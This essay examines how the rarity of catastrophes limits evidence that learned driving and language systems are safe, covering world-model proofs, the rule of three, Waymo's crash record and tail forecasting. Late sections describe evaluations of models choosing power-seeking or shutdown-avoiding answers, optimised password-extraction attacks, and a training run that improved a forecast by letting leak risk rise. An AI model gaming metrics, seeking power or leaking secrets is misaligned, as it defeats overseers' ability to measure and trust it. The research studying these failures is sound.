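# Rare catastrophic events and data scarcity as a limit on scaled learning for safety

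## The argument that scaled learning cannot reach rare catastrophes

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples, and the most dependable way to improve them has been to use more examples, larger models and more computation. But catastrophes such as fatal crashes and record storms are rare, so a dataset contains few or none of them, however well it covers ordinary conditions. Anyone who must certify a learned system as safe therefore has little or no record of how it performs in the situations that could kill people. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in automated driving and weather forecasting, and less in language models.

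A hypothetical driving model handles 999,999 of a million situations correctly. In the remaining one, it mistakes a child in a yellow raincoat for a road sign and does not brake. (This mistake is plausible. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had left out rain and construction zones.) A second model mishandles a thousand of the same situations, each time by slowing for a plastic bag or waiting too long at a green light. The first model scores 99.9999% and the second 99.9%, but the second is safer.

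The two rankings differ because accuracy weights each situation only by its frequency, while risk also weights it by the harm an error causes. Let p(x) be the frequency of situation x, e(x) the model's chance of error in it, and h(x) the harm that follows from an error. Average error is the sum of p(x)e(x) over all situations, and expected harm is the sum of p(x)e(x)h(x). When h is close to zero in almost all situations and enormous in a few, the first sum can fall while the second rises. Training that minimises average error also gives almost no weight to the fatal case, since fixing it raises accuracy by only one part in a million. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as data, model size or computation grows, also describe average behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model whose mean performance improves smoothly may still fail catastrophically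 on rare cases.

An error that occurs in one of every million situations becomes frequent when a system is widely used. Carscoops reported in May 2026 that cars running Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver supervises, were covering about 29 million miles a day. If an unsupervised fleet drove that far, met one situation per mile and made a fatal error in one of every million, it would make 29 fatal errors a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots, that outputs testers would almost never see will turn up regularly once the public uses the model.

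### What a safety proof is about

A high score, then, is not a proof of safety. A fairly exact account of what would be one comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It has three components:

- a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to the system's actions;
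- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether a brake command follows whenever the camera registers a pedestrian. But people care about whether the car hits anyone, and that depends on what happens outside the car. Engineers can write the world model by hand or have a machine learn it. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for learned models, but the logic of a proof is the same for both kinds.

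Every such proof assumes that the world model is accurate. If the model contains no children who step out from behind parked vans, the verifier can return a valid proof and the car can still hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this dependence. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that the system meets its specification for n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that it will do so in reality. In the made-up case, the error rate is one in a million and the run is a million steps, which takes less than twelve days at one step per second. The guaranteed probability for that run is about 37%.

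That 37% is a lower bound, and the real system may be far safer, because most errors in a world model do no harm. But the proof supports no higher figure unless someone can show that the errors occur in harmless situations, and data are scarce in the dangerous ones. Planning can also increase the risk, because a planner does not sample situations at random. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A one-in-a-million error may then occur much more often than once in a million decisions.

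Engineers write world models by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as they have for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that hand-written models may not be accurate enough for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, and that a machine would have to learn those models instead. They add that many learning methods are "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations". They rate world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give, with a black-box learned simulator at level 1 and a model verified as a sound abstraction of physical law at level 4.

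### The bitter lesson

The natural reply is that learned models keep improving and have usually outperformed hand-written ones. The classic statement of this view is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

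His evidence is historical. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat entrants that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks that keep only a few built-in assumptions.

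Sutton grants that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but he argues that progress then reaches a plateau and the built-in knowledge can hold back further gains, while the price of computation keeps falling. He expects this pattern to continue because the world is endlessly complex, and he concludes that designers should build in methods that discover its structure rather than the structure they have already discovered. On this view, a larger network will eventually replace a traffic model written by experts, just as networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

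Given this strong record, scaled learning will probably keep beating other approaches on ordinary performance. But in all four fields, failures did little harm and researchers had plenty of cases on which to measure success. The essay does not address whether its lesson extends to evidence of safety.

### The premises

The argument uses three terms. The tail is the low-probability part of the distribution of situations, where the severe events lie. A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data, so the model's measured accuracy may not apply to it. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data.

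Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, illustrates the first two with road surfaces. Suppose a model has seen dry roads and wet roads. A damp road after rain falls between the two clusters of data, and the model may treat it arbitrarily as either. A frozen road lies far from both, and the model has no basis for a response. Both the damp road and the frozen road are out of distribution. A dry road with spilled oil is trickier, since it belongs to the conditions that the engineers meant to sample and is missing only because it is so uncommon. Difficult scenes can also consist entirely of ordinary things, such as a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. A person resting a hand on a fixed sign and a road worker holding a portable one call for different driving.

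With those terms in hand, the argument runs:

1. Catastrophes are rare.
2. Data on them are therefore thin or absent.
3. The accuracy of a learned model has support only where there were data.
4. A safety proof must cover catastrophes.
5. So the accuracy that a model gains from scale does not carry over to the situations that the proof must cover.

The rarity of catastrophes is an empirical matter, and for driving it is undisputed. Koopman compares the odds of dying in a car crash to those of winning the Powerball grand prize, 1 in 292,201,338, with three tickets for every mile driven, or about one death per 97 million miles. The scarcity of data is also empirical, but it follows partly from arithmetic, because the expected number of events in a record is their rate times the record's size. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes collisions, near-misses and extreme cut-ins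 as exceedingly sparse in driving logs, and adds that standard benchmarks often under-sample the dominant risks.

Most of the disagreement belongs at premise 3, which has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is a logical point about evidence. A test score by itself estimates performance only on the kind of situation the test cases came from. The strong reading is an empirical claim that models perform badly away from their data. A large model might handle frozen roads very well because it learned enough about friction from other sources. The weak reading would still hold in that case, because nobody is entitled to assume the model's success in a proof until someone tests it on ice. The strong reading could be false, and testing it requires experiments.

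Premise 4 is close to a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification. The conclusion then follows from the weak reading alone, if "carry over" means carry over as evidence. The weak reading does not show whether the model will actually fail in a catastrophe.

The premises leave one way out, because a world model can cover a case without predicting it accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where human behaviour is hard to predict, the model can specify a set of possible behaviours and the verifier can check the system against each. A car that allows for any pedestrian doing anything within human running speed needs no data on rare pedestrian behaviour, though it may hardly move. For learned models, they look to Bayesian methods, which consider many candidate theories and so can represent uncertainty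 in unfamiliar situations, but exact versions require too much computation and the approximations are still being developed. They also address the broader worry that the world is too complex to model well enough at all. If so, they argue, every other strategy for safe AI fails too, since each rests on assumptions about the world that a world model only makes explicit. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it doesn't explain where an accurate model of rare events would come from.

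Proponents make the argument in somewhat different forms. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rare events in a space of very many variables provide too little information for deep learning, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. Koopman considers the long tail central, because there are so many different rare events that their combined risk stays large even after engineers have dealt with many of them. He expects robotaxis to need human remote assistants for a long time. Dalrymple and colleagues use the argument to show that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a system.

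Developers of end-to-end driving systems, in which one learned network turns camera images into steering and braking, take the other side. Elon Musk of Tesla is the most explicit of them. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes him as writing that reality has "a super long tail of complexity" and that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data. He accepts that the tail is long but treats covering it as a matter of collecting enough miles.

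### Three kinds of scarcity

Whether that is reasonable depends on what "scarce" means, and the word covers at least three conditions.

Some rare events appear in the data, and collecting more data brings more examples of them. Tesla's running count of supervised miles passed 18 billion in November 2026, according to *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala. At the death rate in Koopman's comparison, human drivers would have had about 185 deaths over that distance, so fatal crashes as a class are common enough to appear in a record that size. Learning from rare examples is still hard. Liu and Feng report that in safety-critical perception, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for unbalanced data cope with ratios below about a thousand to one. Even a familiar hazard can be hard to correct. The robotaxi company Waymo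 updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations now under federal investigation came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Other events are absent from the record but resemble events in it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that day they crossed more than 7,000 of them. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote human before crossing. In Waymo's account, which Stanford CIS quotes, so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and some answers came late. Dead signals were a known event, but thousands of them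 in one afternoon put a load on the system that single signals never had. A model can do well in such a case if what it learned from similar events transfers, but it is hard to tell in advance whether it will.

Some events have never occurred anywhere, so more data from the past cannot supply examples of them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create many such situations, and they advise developers to assume that conditions will shift. In a mild example they give, human drivers may grow more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them, and safety figures from before the change would no longer hold. A model can predict such events only by extrapolating or by using causes that people already understand.

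Musk's 10 billion miles of driving addresses the scarcity of events that are rare but present in the data. It may also help with events that resemble recorded ones. For events without precedent, the number of miles driven matters much less than whether the model has learned something that stays true in new conditions.

### Learning a skill and showing that it has been learned

The mileage figures also don't distinguish the data a system needs to behave well from the data people need to know that it does. Liu and Feng treat the two separately. They argue that rare events get lost among normal ones during training and make the learning signal extremely noisy, and they support this with a theorem. For verification, they say testers would need hundreds of millions of miles on ordinary roads to evaluate a car's safety.

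A person can learn to drive with far less experience than it would take to prove that they drive safely. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn in less than a hundred hours. At 30 miles an hour that is at most 3,000 miles, which is far too little to show that a driver's risk of a fatal crash is one in 97 million miles. A breakthrough that let machines learn from as little experience as people do would therefore solve the training problem, but proving the machines safe would be as hard as before.

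Musk's estimate was of the miles needed for learning. Tesla's total passed 10 billion miles in May 2026 without unsupervised driving in customers' cars. In October, the company said it would launch this in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside the zones of its own robotaxi service, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. This is consistent with Musk's estimate, since he said only that the miles were necessary, but it makes mileage a poor guide to when the cars will be able to drive unsupervised.

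Supervised miles are even weaker evidence that a car can drive alone, because a human was ready to take over during all of them. Tesla keeps a separate count for robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in the car, which Amar Ujala put at about 6 million miles in late November, one three-thousandth of the supervised total. A week later Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included supervised driving. Kothari also reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously. Liu and Feng called testing on that scale impractical in 2024, but a large operator can now gather the evidence for common kinds of crash by running its service. It cannot do the same for a major earthquake or a hurricane, and Koopman notes that the robotaxi companies have not yet been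 through either.

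## Setting a failure rate and counting the evidence for it

How many miles or hours are enough depends on the claim they have to support, and "safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies a harm, a unit of exposure and the highest acceptable rate. For cars, the usual measure is deaths per mile, with human drivers as the standard. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, uses the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

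The same limit can be expressed per decision. A car that averages 25 miles an hour and makes ten decisions a second makes 1,440 decisions per mile, so to match the human death rate it can make at most one fatal decision in about 130 billion. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day and may give one catastrophic answer a year has a stricter limit of one in 365 billion.

Regulators based the failure limit for airliners on the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Certification guidance therefore set a limit of one accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. It assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, so each could occur at most once per billion flight hours.

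Two failure rates being compared must also count the same thing. Waymo points out that American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed cars, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. A fleet that drove exactly as well as people do would look more than 70% worse than them if its rate were compared with the 1.9.

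### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When that chance is under 5%, a clean run would be a surprise, so a tester who sees one can rule out p at 95% confidence. The highest rate that a clean run does not rule out is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

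For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure support a failure rate below 3 in 1,000, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million such trials.

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99% it becomes 4.6, and at 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, it becomes 0.7. At 95% confidence, the bound rises to 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so supporting the same claim takes 58% more testing with one failure than with none.

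The rule holds only if the trials resemble actual use and the system stays the same throughout. The formula does not include the model's size or average accuracy. A larger model may fail less often, but the tester needs just as many failure-free trials to show that it meets a given failure rate.

### How many miles

Applying the rule to the death rate for human drivers gives Kalra and Paddock's best-known number, 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during that time would raise the requirement to 435 million miles.

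A test drive with no deaths requires the fewest miles, but it shows only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far the cars must drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. The precision depends on the number of deaths counted, and reaching 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Showing that the cars are better than people is harder still. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, 5 billion miles would give testers only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles. For an improvement of 5%, the requirement is 215 billion, which would occupy the hundred cars for nearly 10,000 years. Milder outcomes need far fewer miles because they happen more often:

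| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after a clean run | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

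Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were fixed and exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and safer vehicles may lower it further.

A fleet of more than a hundred cars could cover the required miles sooner. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes an exchange in which Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, calculates that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. He calls the RAND report's figure of 400 years silly. Kalra had made a similar calculation herself in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016), where she noted that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks and that "widespread deployment will be the true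 test".

The arithmetic is right, but Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replies in the same exchange that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins. A fleet of 100,000 cars produces the evidence quickly because the public is already exposed to their failures.

### One failure in a billion hours

In aviation, even a large fleet does not help much. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, a single unit would need about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand units would need about 340 years.

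Requirements of this kind led Strigini and Bev Littlewood to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), as the two recalled in *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (2011). They treated the problem as Bayesian. An assessor starts with beliefs about the failure rate, watches the system run and updates those beliefs. Suppose that the assessor knows so little at the start that all failure rates λ seem equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the updated belief has density t·e^(−λt), and the chance that the system survives a further s hours is

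∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s).

For s = t, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running another billion hours without failing is about one in a million. Strigini says that in their aviation example, the hours flown before certification added almost nothing to the assessor's existing confidence.

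Engineers had hoped to avoid so much testing. One idea was to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate it. Another was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), conclude that the curves do not remove the need for excessive testing and that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. If one failure in a thousand affects both versions, the pair fails together once in 100 million hours, a hundred times more often than independence predicts. Testers would have to run the pair for about that long to observe a joint failure. The same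 problem affects any driving system that relies on a second learned model to catch the errors of the first, particularly if both were trained on the same data.

### Starting from some confidence

The calculation that gave a one-half chance assumed near-total ignorance, and assessors usually know more than that. Strigini observes that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, and that these justify some confidence before the car has driven a mile. But a full Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend their choices.

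Strigini and his colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference partly to get around this. The assessor states only a little, for instance a 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some ambitious target ε. The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. In the simplest case, all of the assessor's trust sits exactly at ε, and all of the doubt sits just above the limit p that the car has to meet, where driving refutes it most slowly. If the assessor's starting confidence is θ, then after n miles without a death, confidence that the rate is below p is at least

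θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Let p be the human death rate and ε a tenth of it. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs 76 million miles without a death to reach 95%. Starting at 50% requires 300 million miles, slightly more than the rule of three requires, and starting at 10% requires 524 million.

Prior evidence can thus save a developer about 200 million miles, but only if it is good. For a learned driving model, average accuracy cannot provide that evidence, because it is the measure that missed the rare cases. Strigini cautions that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this method, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

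### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is enough to provide some meaningful evidence about their failure rate.

Over that distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024). Chance does not plausibly explain gaps that large. The 95% interval for a count of 3 is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 serious crashes would be roughly 85% fewer than 58.

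These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, but outsiders can check them. Waymo takes its crash data from reports that federal regulators require, publishes the data, and uses methods its researchers described in peer-reviewed journals. It counts every crash regardless of fault, and it weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The average human driver is a lenient standard, though, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers but says that nobody knows how many miles they drive.

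The record therefore supports a fairly strong claim about injuries on surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and none of the five areas gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

On deaths alone, Waymo makes no claim, since it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even a spotless record would thus fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. (The match is rough. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using national averages for this reason.)

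This gap may close soon if the cars are as safe as the injury figures suggest. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles is for detecting small improvements, and large ones take fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national rate, it would have an 87% chance of recording at most two deaths in 578 million miles. That result would rule out a death rate as high as the national one at 95% confidence. Waymo's June 2026 update covered miles through the end of March, and the latest figures add roughly 50 million more. At that pace, Waymo would reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027.

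### Updates and new cities

All these calculations assume the system doesn't change, but Waymo's total combines miles from every software version the company has run without a driver. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for a comparison, and that recent miles dominate the total because the service has grown so much.

The first defence also shows the difficulty. Suppose the company replaced its software once a month. At the current pace, each version would drive about 17 million miles, and a month without deaths would only support a claim that the death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate. To claim a lower rate for the current version, the company would have to count miles driven by earlier versions and assume that the current one is at least as safe.

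Chambers, an engineer, thinks this assumption is never safe. He says that changing any line of code or neural-network parameter invalidates a claim based on operating hours. He cites the internet company Cloudflare, where one bad firewall rule caused a worldwide outage in July 2019.

Taken literally, this would mean that no regularly updated product could build up a record, which seems too strict, since most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged. But while an engineer who edits one function in an ordinary program can often list what else depends on it, retraining a network changes millions of parameters at once, and nobody can list which rare situations the new version handles differently. An update could improve average performance but handle one of those situations worse, and the miles driven since the update would be far too few to reveal it.

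Strigini compares the problem to certifying airliners. Most large types have had low accident rates, but someone certifying a new type still has to judge whether it will be like them or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design. Waymo similarly uses its crash record as a check after the fact and relies on a separate safety argument to approve each release.

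A new city also weakens the count, because even the same system faces different trials there. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles in those cities. By June 2026 it had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and its table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no better than them would have had none about 15% of the time. The Atlanta figure is therefore weak evidence. Los Angeles also shows a 100% reduction, but the evidence there is strong because human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the 67 million miles driven.

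### Extrapolating from milder events

If deaths are too rare to count, testers can count a more common event and estimate the death rate from it. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes, arguing that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal whether a person or a computer is driving. A developer would then need only about a million miles of driving.

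Estimating a death rate from crash counts works only if crashes turn into deaths at the same rate for machines as for people, and Waymo's figures give reason to doubt that. Compared with human drivers, its cars have cut injury crashes by 96% at intersections but rear-end ones by only 48%. Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of its injury crashes, against about a sixth for human drivers. Serious crashes have also fallen by more than injury crashes have. This change in the mix of crashes has probably worked in Waymo's favour so far, but it might not for another system.

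Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a more careful way to extrapolate. It needs a measurement of how severe each event was, or how close it came to disaster. Under fairly general conditions, measurements above a high threshold u follow a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. If events above u occur at rate r, then events above a higher level x occur at a rate of about

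r · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes r · e^(−(x − u)/σ), so the tail falls off exponentially. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ puts an upper limit on severity.

Suppose a fleet records how hard a car must brake to avoid each hazard it meets. A car on dry asphalt can brake at about 9 metres per second squared, so a hazard that demands more ends in a crash. Hazards that demand more than 4 metres per second squared come up once every 1,000 miles, and σ is 0.5. If ξ is zero, the formula predicts one crash every 22 million miles. If ξ is 0.1, it predicts one every million miles. If ξ is −0.1, it predicts no crashes, because the tail ends at exactly 9.

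A developer would need a lot of data to know ξ precisely enough. After 100 such hazards, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish these three cases. After 10,000 hazards, which take 10 million miles, the standard error falls to about 0.01. If σ stays at 0.5, the plausible crash rate then ranges from one in 9 million miles to one in 70 million. The developer learns more this way than from a crash-free record over the same 10 million miles, which could show only that crashes are rarer than one in 3.3 million miles.

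More data on mild events cannot correct an extrapolation when the worst events have a different cause. Suppose that the same cars fail to detect a certain kind of pedestrian and hit one every 5 million miles on average. The car either sees the pedestrian in time or never brakes, so these failures don't appear in the log of hard braking. After a million miles, the fleet has an 82% chance of having had no such accident. Its engineers would predict one crash in 22 million miles, when the true figure is one in about 4 million. More hard-braking data would increase their confidence in this estimate without correcting it.

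### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models are better suited to this kind of extrapolation, because testers can measure how close a model came to misbehaving even when it behaved well. A model generates text by random sampling, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. The risk in a large deployment often comes mainly from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

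Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the evaluation to the logarithm of the number of queries. This corresponds to the case ξ = 0 above. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1.1% and one in 1,000 has at least 6.6%. The scores are −1.5 and −1.0, half a point apart. The line rises another half point for each further factor of ten, reaching −0.5 for one query in 10,000 and 0 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 19% and 37%. In this example, a test of 1,000 queries is used to estimate the risk in a deployment of 100,000.

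Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because the forecasts that missed were often far off.

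The method also worked when the bad behaviour was choosing an answer rather than giving a dangerous recipe. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended use.

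Their largest simulated deployment was at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation, while real ones handle billions of queries a day. They expect the line to hold at that scale, but they did not test it. They also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, whereas in real deployments attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when an evaluation lacks a kind of input that occurs in deployment. Its hypothetical example is a prompt that occurs once in 100 million prompts and makes a chatbot likely to comply with a harmful request. An evaluation of a million prompts would probably not include it, but a deployment of ten billion would include it about a hundred times.

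Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into three parts. The first is random noise, which on average makes the forecast somewhat too high when the line uses ten scores, as it did for Jones and colleagues. The second comes from curvature in the tail, which can push the forecast either way. The third appears when only the deployment contains the rare, risky kind of input, and it always pushes the forecast down because the line describes only the common inputs. This third error has no useful limit. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst scores that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough.

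The downward bias also appeared with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and scored eleven models on how likely they were to start a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In a safety argument, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it makes a system look safer than it is.

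If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula cannot help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small mock evaluation and a large mock deployment, measure the forecast's error, and train the model to reduce it. Training could also reduce the error by raising the model's risk on common inputs until the line fits. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leaked password rose from 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise a risk score.

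They tested it on a language model told to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training for a better score did.

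Importance sampling, which deliberately draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur, is another way to observe rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer to extrapolate because provoking many severe failures can itself be dangerous. But their training also needs a deployment-sized set of inputs that includes the rare kind, and they tested the results only on new examples of the kinds of input the model had trained on. Their method can make a known type of attack predictable from a small evaluation, but it can't include a type that nobody has thought of.

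## Judging whether more data and larger models improve rare cases

A larger model needs just as much testing as a small one, but it may well fail less often. Average error can't show whether any improvement extends to rare cases, because one model can have a lower average error than another and still make the more dangerous mistakes, as in the yellow-raincoat example.

Two mathematical arguments imply that training is especially inefficient on rare cases, but both rest on assumptions that real driving data may not meet.

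### The curse of rarity

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the network's parameters, and averages these changes. The average estimates the gradient, the direction of change that would most improve the network over all the data. The estimate is noisy because each batch is only a sample.

Liu and Feng prove a theorem about this noise. They divide situations into normal ones and critical ones, which have probability p, and define rarity as r = −log₁₀ p, so a one-in-a-million event has r = 6. They compare the ordinary estimate with one that samples the same data but sets the contribution of every normal example to zero. The two estimates agree on average, but the variance of the ordinary one is at least 10^r times larger.

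For r = 6, the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance of the other, and its typical error is at least a thousand times larger. To make the two equally precise, a developer would need batches a million times the size for the ordinary estimate. Since 10^r equals 1/p, the variance ratio is proportional to one over the probability, so an event ten times rarer makes it ten times larger. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in rarity, which makes it sound worse than it is.

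Even the estimate that uses only critical data requires enough examples for critical ones to appear. If a typical example changes a parameter by about s, critical examples, which occur with probability p, contribute about ps to the gradient. With n examples, the noise is about s/√n in the ordinary estimate and s√(p/n) in the critical-only one. The noise falls to the size of the gradient after about 1/p² examples in the ordinary estimate and 1/p in the critical-only one. For a one-in-a-million event, the ordinary estimate therefore needs about a trillion examples, and the critical-only estimate needs about a million.

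The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The changes from normal examples average out to zero.
- The squared size of a change has nothing to do with whether the example is critical.

Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly, but the two suit different stages of training. They say critical and normal examples produce changes of similar size mainly at the start, when the parameters are random. A driving model is then still learning from normal examples to stay in its lane and stop at red lights, so the effects of those examples don't cancel out. The effects do cancel out once the model has mastered ordinary driving, but by then each normal example may change the model very little, while the critical ones it still gets wrong change it a lot. If a critical example changed the model a thousand times as much as a normal one, the million-fold ratio would shrink to about two.

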